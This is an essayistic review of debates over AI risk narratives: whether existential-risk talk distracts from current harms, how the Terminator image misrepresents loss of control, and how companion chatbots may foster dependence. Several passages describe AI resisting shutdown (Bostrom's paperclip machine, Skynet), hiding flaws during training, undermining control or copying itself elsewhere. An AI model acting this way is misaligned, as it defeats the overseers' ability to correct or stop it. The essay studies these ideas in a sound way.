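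Bory and colleagues think that strong narratives dominate. They accept that nobody can rule out the scenarios in them, but fear that discrimination, fake images and the copying of artists' work will get too little attention as a result. They also think that strong narratives influence spending. Their example is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is the key moral priority of our time. Rich people who hold it may spend money on remote catastrophes instead of existing problems.

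In government documents, however, they found that AI policy was "strong in the framing and weak in the detail". A draft report for a European Parliament committee suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire, but regulations mostly deal with specific systems and uses. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, found much the same in eight World Health Organization reports, where the few strong narratives appeared only in introductory passages. This is a problem for the distraction hypothesis, because if legislators open with grand claims and then regulate face recognition, the claims have not distracted them. Bory and colleagues warn only that concrete harms "might fade into the background" of politics, and they support this with examples rather than counts.

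Their classification also assumes that all existing AI is narrow, which is harder to accept for a language model that writes software, drafts contracts and gives medical advice than for a chess program. A news story about such a model getting around its developers' restrictions would count as weak by their definition because the system exists, even though the story's theme would be loss of control.

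### Who gains from talk of doom

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes its main charges in a reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors also objected that such talk feeds an AI race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

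Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender made the case more angrily in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The existing harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Meanwhile, hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That summer, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still holds this view in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty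 Associate says* (2026), which quotes her telling the BBC that companies direct attention elsewhere while their industry damages the environment and exploits workers.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives a fuller list of what companies stand to gain. Talk of existential risk makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also gives executives access to regulators, who may come to think that only the industry can protect them. A company can appear responsible by calling for rules on a hypothetical machine, without accepting rules on the products it sells. For example, if artists accuse a company of copying their work, a law that makes it pay them could be expensive, but one that applies only to future systems able to escape human control costs it nothing this year. Media companies gain too, because alarming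 stories attract readers.

Bristow and colleagues add that sincere academics may unintentionally serve corporate interests when they talk about existential risk. Readers cannot easily check this claim, since its source is one of several references the team withheld because of the subject's sensitivity.

A more basic problem is that the list counts both avoiding regulation and getting burdensome regulation that small competitors cannot afford as benefits. A company might well want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, but if both lax and strict laws count as evidence that doom talk serves companies, no law could count against the claim. It would be better to test whether the companies that warn most about extinction also lobby hardest against rules on copyright, privacy and working conditions.

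Not all companies talk about doom. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. An executive may also have commercial reasons for saying that, since a frightened government could restrict what his company sells. A company can also profit from talk of doom that it did nothing to start.

### The Bletchley summit

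People who argue that this crowding out happens in institutions usually cite the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where political and corporate leaders expressed concern that humanity might lose control of AI. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Bory and colleagues think the summit showed an alliance between governments and technologists that could "derail necessary debates and policymaking" about the harms of existing systems.

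Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by arguing that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. They compare it with climate summits, which give global warming priority over habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison works only if everyday harms are local, and many are not. A company may sell the same hiring software in dozens of countries, and a fake video can cross borders in seconds. The summit's name also drew criticism. Bristow and colleagues note that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

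The critics have a good case about time, because a minister who spends an afternoon on loss of control cannot spend it on discrimination. But the Bletchley summit took time away from discrimination only if ministers would otherwise have worked on it. If they were invited because of fear of extinction, they might not have met without that fear. The critics' case would be stronger if they could show that the government had dropped a planned meeting on everyday harms, or had moved officials from that work to prepare for the summit.

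### Premises and objections

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the argument from the press and from blogs and turned them into a formal one. They do not claim that any particular critic holds all of it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so he has a stake in the dispute. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

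1. Talk of existential risk from AI
   - increases hype and investment,
   - leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation,
   - leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and
   - leads politicians to concentrate legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

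Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect in the first premise exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms.

Critics of the argument agree that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on current harms. Defenders of the argument can accept that ChatGPT was the main cause and still maintain that the warnings contributed, but they would have to show how much.

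Executives are prominent in AI policy, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to their existing power and resources. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction. Tobacco and energy executives gained influence over policy by playing risks down, and a danger as large as extinction should strengthen the case for regulation. The defence has a good answer to the tobacco comparison. Tobacco companies denied that the cigarettes they were selling did harm, but an AI company can warn about its future systems without admitting that its current ones hurt anybody. It can therefore play down present risks while talking up future ones.

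Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies' public statements dwell on the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which looks more like suppressing talk of danger than encouraging it. These are only two cases, and Google was responding to a public embarrassment. A systematic comparison of what companies volunteer with what they say when forced would be more informative.

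On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues' main example is the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians did not ignore immediate harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's reasons for the veto also support their argument less than the veto itself does. One reason was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones, which is itself a complaint about misplaced attention.

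The second premise assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and cite indicators compiled by Erich Grunewald that suggest interest in current harms held steady or grew. They accept that talk of existential risk may cause some distraction, but not that it has caused much.

Their reconstruction is harder to defend than it needs to be because it requires all four effects at once. A critic who thinks that executives have captured the debate need not believe anything about investment. None of the premises is about what ordinary people notice or worry about, so refuting the reconstruction would also not refute the psychological claim that *The Terminator* makes biased software harder to think of.

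Both premises are empirical, though critics tend to treat the second as obvious. Researchers could trace whether the people and grants now devoted to extinction risk came from work on discrimination or from other fields, such as nuclear security or mathematics. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing such claims, and report that people on the two sides disagree even about whether they compete for resources. Such evidence would not settle how much attention a distant catastrophe deserves.

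### A small chance of a very large harm

Price addresses that question in his reply to *Nature*. He wrote an earlier version of the reply with Matthew Connelly. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and he suggests "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for this principle.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while NASA engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Because AI could kill eight billion people, Price turns to a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this as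 a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people means an average of 800 deaths. At 1 in 100, the shuttle engineers' estimate, the figure is 80 million.

The principle puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger than on those who want to discuss it. Price compares this with criminal courts, which demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He objects that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to reject the warnings about AI with the certainty that such high stakes require, though he does not claim that the warnings are correct.

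One objection is that anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible enough outcome and giving it a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the experts who are worried think the probability is much higher than that. He concedes that the shuttle engineers had a more direct claim to expertise, since they had designed the part that failed, while the AI systems that cause most concern did not yet exist when he wrote. But he notes that decisions about risk often have to rely on rough and disputed estimates.

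This is a convincing answer to the demand to stop talking about doomsday. It is weaker against the distraction hypothesis, because a rule about when to take a danger seriously does not determine what share of a research budget or a summit it should get. Someone could accept Price's whole argument and still think that extinction got too much of the programme at Bletchley. His comparison with the courts also assumes that a false alarm does little harm. If critics are right that attention to extinction keeps governments from preventing wrongful arrests and refused loans, those harms are among the consequences of a false alarm. They would have to be enormous to outweigh a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, but much smaller harms could outweigh a 1 in 10 million chance.

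Price argues that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, and quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's observation that decisions made now about technology may constrain people later. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise suggest that fixing current problems could help to prevent extinction. For example, an independent inspector with access to a company's models could look for discrimination and for signs that the models resist correction. Other measures address only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic material from training data, which is a priority in some accounts of current harm but would be ineffective if some accounts of existential risk are right.

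## The case that the Terminator image hides the real problem of losing control

Many people who fear losing control of AI are sick of *The Terminator*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. In MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he complained about journalists "putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article". Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* reports the same complaint from Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that real AI systems have "no malevolence". Unlike Crawford and Calo, Yudkowsky and Javorsky are worried about losing control of AI, and they think the film gives people the wrong idea of that danger.

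Loss of control, as researchers define it, can happen without the film's hatred, robots or war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

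### Hatred and badly chosen goals

In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the computer scientist Stuart Russell blamed the "standard model" of AI. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary of the lectures, explains that under this model people give a machine objectives and leave it to find a way to achieve them. The machine cannot detect that its objectives are badly chosen. Swoboda and colleagues use Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

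A bad goal would do little harm if people could correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, retold in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), suggests why they might not be able to. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no malice towards people, but it might kill them to stop them switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. Staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help a machine achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. He also argues that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily stop making paperclips.

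The Terminator films are closer to the real problem of losing control than critics of the image suppose. A writer called skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum points to the films' dialogue. In the first film, the military computer Skynet exterminates humanity because it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, it fights back when its panicking operators try to shut it down. Skynet is protecting itself, much as Bostrom's paperclip machine would.

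Still, people may misremember the film. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, described the genre on a 2021 podcast as robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". If she remembers it that way, many people who saw *The Terminator* once in 1984 may too. Also, in the lines skluug quotes, nobody gives Skynet a badly chosen goal, which is the part that matters most to Russell.

### Robots, awakenings and wars

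Loss of control does not require a robot body either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends monitoring systems with advanced hacking skills in case they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. Skynet is also software, but a reader who expects the Terminator's metal skeleton might see nothing wrong with a program that had quietly copied itself to another company's machines.

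In *Terminator 2*, Skynet "becomes self aware at 2:14 AM Eastern time, August 29th". Russell considers machine consciousness irrelevant to the danger, according to the summary of his lectures. In the usual argument, the trouble starts in ordinary training. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that an AI that mostly does what its developers want in training may not do so once it becomes more capable. The fault could therefore be present for years while the system behaved well. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that some existing systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

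A sudden jump in ability, however, does belong to the classic argument. Swoboda and colleagues trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, until it far exceeded any human's. In the film's version, Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate" shortly before it becomes self-aware, but the classic argument doesn't include a machine becoming self-aware.

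The war between humans and machines is harder to defend. Skynet's machines fight humans on roughly equal terms, presumably because the plot needs humans to have a chance. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth's resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity along the way. The Bulwark's *How Movies Can Better Prep Us for the AI Threat* highlights the same point, that AI might eliminate humanity "incidentally", and contrasts it with the usual film.

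People can also lose control of AI without anybody dying or any machine resisting. The *Singapore Consensus* includes passively giving up control among the ways to lose it. For example, officials might stop checking a system's recommendations because it is nearly always right, and years later have nobody left who could check them.

But some researchers do expect something like a war. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one of them, machines seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

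### Sudden and slow catastrophes

The film is least suited to depicting risks that don't involve a single catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

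She describes a "perfect storm" in 2040 to show how this could happen. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack smart refrigerators and mirrors and use networks of these devices to attack power grids. Citizens resist government surveillance, and governments respond by watching them more closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse.

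*The Terminator* can represent only the decisive hypothesis. Skynet turns on humanity on a specific date, and it is a single machine that someone could in principle unplug. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario has no such date and no single culprit. Suppose the last straw is an attack that shuts down the electricity supply. Anyone watching for a machine uprising would see criminals and a power cut, and would have noticed nothing in the preceding years, as the conditions that made the power cut fatal developed.

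Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that a slow route to catastrophe makes sense but not how likely it is. Most of the systems in it could be doing exactly what criminals, companies or governments tell them, so it is not always a story about losing control. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

The accumulative hypothesis also changes the dispute over distraction. If misinformation and surveillance can contribute to a collapse, then people who work on them are also working on existential risk, and a film that hides these harms obscures part of both problems. Kasirzadeh thinks this could reconcile the two camps, though she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A wrongly refused loan harms the applicant without threatening civilisation, and campaigners against such refusals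 would still have to compete for attention with catastrophic risks.

### Too silly or too far away

The film's critics fear that, besides misrepresenting the danger, it makes people less likely to take any version of it seriously, because a warning that resembles a film is easy to laugh at. Piper said that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk by making people think of something ridiculous. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, evidently anticipates this reaction, since the first objection it lists is "Sounds a lot like science fiction."

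Journalists use the film to dismiss the subject. The programme description for BBC Radio 4's *How real is the existential threat from AI?* (2024) opens with the claim that "Terminator-style threats from AI do not currently exist" and the question of why anyone is spending money on "a problem that isn't real". That is a poor inference, because a program could resist correction without resembling the Terminator. The website Mind Matters ran a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book under the headline *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025), although the AI they describe needs no grudge against anyone. But these writers may have rejected the warnings for other reasons and brought up the Terminator afterwards.

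People can also accept that something like the film might happen, but only long after they are dead. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, and the students typically placed such dangers 100 to 200 years ahead.

In 2017 Russell and his colleagues made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about a tiny drone that kills people with an explosive charge, and showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In BBC News' *Reith Lectures* interview, he recalls the Russian ambassador sneering that it was "just science fiction" and nothing to worry about for 25 or 30 years. About three weeks later, Russell says, a Turkish manufacturer announced a slightly larger version of the weapon. BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* quotes him blaming *The Terminator* for the belief that autonomous weapons are fictional. But the anecdote is about weapons, which can be dangerous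 even under perfect control. The ambassador may also have had stronger reasons than a film to postpone the subject.

Little direct evidence shows that people discount warnings about AI because the warnings resemble fiction. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this may happen, but they inferred it from interviews rather than measuring it. The nearest thing to a test is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up to a survey about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In the original survey, 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the researchers asked people who disagreed why they did, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities, especially climate change, mattered more. Some of them may have ranked AI low because it reminded them of a film, though they did not give that as their reason.

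Experts who play down the danger have arguments that don't come from films. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun is an optimist, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They agree about the current state of the technology and that human extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The study covers what experts say in public and did not test for resemblance to films, so it does not show how a casual newspaper reader reacts.

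An experiment could test whether mentioning *The Terminator* changes how people respond to warnings about losing control of AI. Researchers would give people the same warning about a system that resists being switched off, with or without the film's name, and ask how likely the danger is and when it might arrive. Lower estimates of likelihood among those who saw the name would support the concern that it invites ridicule, and later dates would support the concern that it makes the danger seem far off. If neither appeared, campaigners could worry less about the image.

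### Using the film anyway

People who warn about AI should stop disowning *The Terminator*, skluug argues. The case for concern rests on two claims, that people may one day create an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Anyone who has seen the film already understands both. Telling them that the real danger is nothing like the film, and then describing machines that wipe out humanity, is confusing. Skluug also considers it dishonest if the speaker's real motive is to avoid sounding silly.

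Fiction may have helped a cause before. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which drew wide attention at about the time that American politicians of both parties came to support the search for dangerous asteroids. But news of a comet hitting Jupiter also contributed to that support. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

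Researchers sometimes use the frightening image when they talk to politicians. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that public policy should guard against "creating monsters that could turn against humans", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that there were computer science arguments for how this could happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares describes a wider disagreement over tactics. Some campaigners think cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of caution and might respond to a blunt warning.

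The film is less helpful once people are alarmed and want to know what to do. According to the description of his fourth lecture in BBC's *AI: A Future for humans?* (2021), Russell proposes building machines that know they are uncertain what humans want, and that are therefore cautious and willing to be switched off. A politician who took *The Terminator* as a guide might ban armed robots instead. That could be a good law, but it would not apply to a badly trained program that runs a company's computers.

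## The case that the companion image hides dependence and manipulation

Critics of the companion image worry that it makes AI look too harmless. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend will probably judge it as she judges her friends, by how kind and helpful it is. She may never ask which company owns it, how that company makes money from her visits or how well she would cope without it. But she would suspect a commercial motive if an employee of the same company phoned her and offered to discuss her marriage every evening.

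The argument is that human-like design both makes people rely on AI more and keeps them from noticing the risks of doing so. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. Many gamblers know what slot machines cost them and play every evening anyway, so people could also depend on friendly chatbots while being aware of the risks.

### ELIZA and *Her*

The worry is almost as old as chatbots. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out words the user typed and turned them into questions. If a user mentioned her mother, ELIZA might respond with a question about her family, though it did not understand the word. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

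In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. He was also alarmed that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. He argued that computers should not do certain kinds of work, including psychotherapy, even if they became able to, because that work requires one human to understand another.

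In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They distinguish anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human qualities to a machine, from anthropomorphic design, in which a company gives the machine a name, a voice or emotional language. They expect language models to strengthen the effect, because until recently fluent conversation always came from a person. Knowing that the other party is a computer may not prevent the effect, and evidently didn't for Weizenbaum's secretary.

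People disagree more about how much modern chatbots understand than about how much ELIZA did, but the argument about dependence applies whether or not chatbots understand their users. People can rely too heavily even on a friend who understands them perfectly, and such a friend is also well placed to manipulate them.

Fiction has given companies a ready-made way to present a talking machine. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Johansson. On the day of the demonstration, Sam Altman posted just the word "her". Johansson then said he had asked her the year before to voice the product and she had declined. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice was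 not an imitation and belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson.

Altman's post shows that he expected the film to help people understand the product. It does not show that the film influenced the design, since a pleasant voice is an obvious choice for a talking assistant. *Her* is also an odd choice for promoting an assistant, because its hero panics when Samantha is briefly unavailable, learns that she is in love with 641 other people, and ends up alone when she leaves. Anyone who remembered the whole plot would have been reminded of the danger of dependence, so critics of the companion image have to assume that most people remembered the voice rather than the plot.

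### From human-like cues to influence

*Her* presents the relationship ready-made, but researchers have tried to explain how such relationships develop. According to *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, human-like features encourage people to attribute feelings or consciousness to an AI system. That helps create rapport, and people who feel rapport disclose more about themselves. Critics add that someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may come to rely on it, and that this reliance gives the company that runs it a way to influence the user.

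Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested several of these steps at once in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from very cold to very warm. The warmer versions were more "relationship-seeking", meaning they were more likely to joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the effects of warmth.

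The trial supported the first step. People who talked to the warmer versions scored about 11 percentage points higher on whether AI seems conscious and 5 points higher on whether it really is, though most participants still believed it is not. They also moved 14 points from seeing their chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. That was one of the largest effects in the trial, although the average participant still placed their chatbot closer to a tool.

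The results on trust are less clear. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. They found that warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's thoughts predicted how far people trusted a system and how useful they thought it was. Kirk and colleagues' participants, however, rated the warmer versions as more likeable but no more helpful, so they seem to have kept the two qualities apart. This counts against one reading critics could give the first result, that people mistake kindness for usefulness.

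Warmth also increased disclosure, but only by about 2.5 points. People were comfortable sharing personal information with every version, including the cold ones, with an average score of 68 out of 100. An interview in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) suggests a reason. A user of Replika, an AI companion app, found it easier to confide in the chatbot than in friends because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". The companion appealed to her partly because it was *not* human, so a more mechanical design might not have made her more discreet.

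To measure reliance, Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Warmth raised the reliance score by less than 3 points. The topic of conversation had a larger effect, with people assigned to emotional topics scoring almost 9 points higher than those assigned to discuss British policy.

The last step, from reliance to influence, has the least evidence. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, cite research in which people who trusted Replika became susceptible to its encouragement of self-harm and disordered eating. That is a grave danger, but it differs from deliberate manipulation, in which a company would tune a companion to sell things or to discourage users from leaving. *Does My Chatbot Have an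 Agenda?* (2026) describes a power that would make such manipulation possible, which is that the company can remove a companion's affectionate behaviour or put it behind a paywall. Some users have reported "genuine grief" after such changes, and a user who would grieve over her companion would find it hard to refuse a price rise. To show that companies exploit this power, researchers would have to examine how the companies train and sell their products.

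### Trials of dependence

Critics and defenders of chatbots can both cite a four-week randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. They also scored higher on problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

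These correlations do not show that the chatbot caused the harm. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and each participant received $100, according to an accompanying report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). People who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours may respond differently.

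The researchers did assign the type of chatbot at random, and the results contradict the simple claim that a more human-like machine creates more dependence. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage disappeared with heavy use. But the text version was warmer in one respect, since automated classifiers rated 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Comparing the two voices is therefore a better test of warmth than comparing text with voice, and the engaging voice did no worse than the neutral one. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use than text was.

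Kirk and colleagues, who varied warmth over a wider range, did find that it increased attachment. Participants with warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their enjoyment of the warmth faded. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

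Wanting something more while liking it less is a known warning sign in addiction research. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will develop it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when emotional conversations with a warm version are compared with political conversations with a cold one. The effect on attachment peaked at moderate warmth, because people found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak.

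Still, sadness at the end of a conversation does not mean that the chatbot has done harm. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks, though that may be too short a time for friendships to suffer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 217 described companionship as part of the relationship, up from 173 in the first survey. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

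This pattern could arise because companions displaced friends, or because people turned to companions after losing touch with friends. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. The association was also weak. Someone who used chatbots substantially more than average, by one standard deviation, would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced time with others. Earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing, and almost two-thirds of the original users did not complete the second survey.

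Companions may not be unusually habit-forming, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This weakens the case that companions are inherently addictive, but it doesn't address the worry about influence, since people may tell a companion, and the company behind it, about private matters such as a divorce that they wouldn't reveal by playing word games.

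### Do human-like cues lower perceived risk?

None of these studies shows that a friendly design conceals risk. It would do so only if its human-like cues made people see less risk, or think of it less readily, than they would with an equally risky but plainer machine.

In the largest experiment to measure perceived risk, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the adviser's picture (a computer or a man's photograph), name (a bot number or "David") and style (mechanical or friendly), then asked participants how risky it would be to follow the advice. A friendly style made the adviser seem more human, while the name David had no effect.

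Reani and colleagues emphasise that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, but their results give this limited support. The cues they assigned at random did not significantly change how much participants trusted the adviser. Human-likeness was linked to trust only when they compared participants by how human each one found the adviser, which depends partly on personality. Someone who tends to see machines as human may also be more trusting, whatever the design.

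In that comparison, people who found the adviser more human had more confidence in its competence, and people with more confidence in its competence saw less risk. But overall, those who found it more human rated the advice as slightly riskier, perhaps because a friendly tone reminded some of them of a salesman.

The balance depended on how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who knew little, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with a 0.09-point reduction in perceived risk through trust in the adviser's competence. It was also associated with a direct increase of 0.04 points, but that could easily have been chance. Among those who knew a lot, the reduction was 0.06 points and the direct increase was 0.16. So human-likeness may reassure beginners and make experts more wary. That would fit the critics' argument, since few people are experts on AI companions.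 But on the seven-point risk scale, these differences are all very small.

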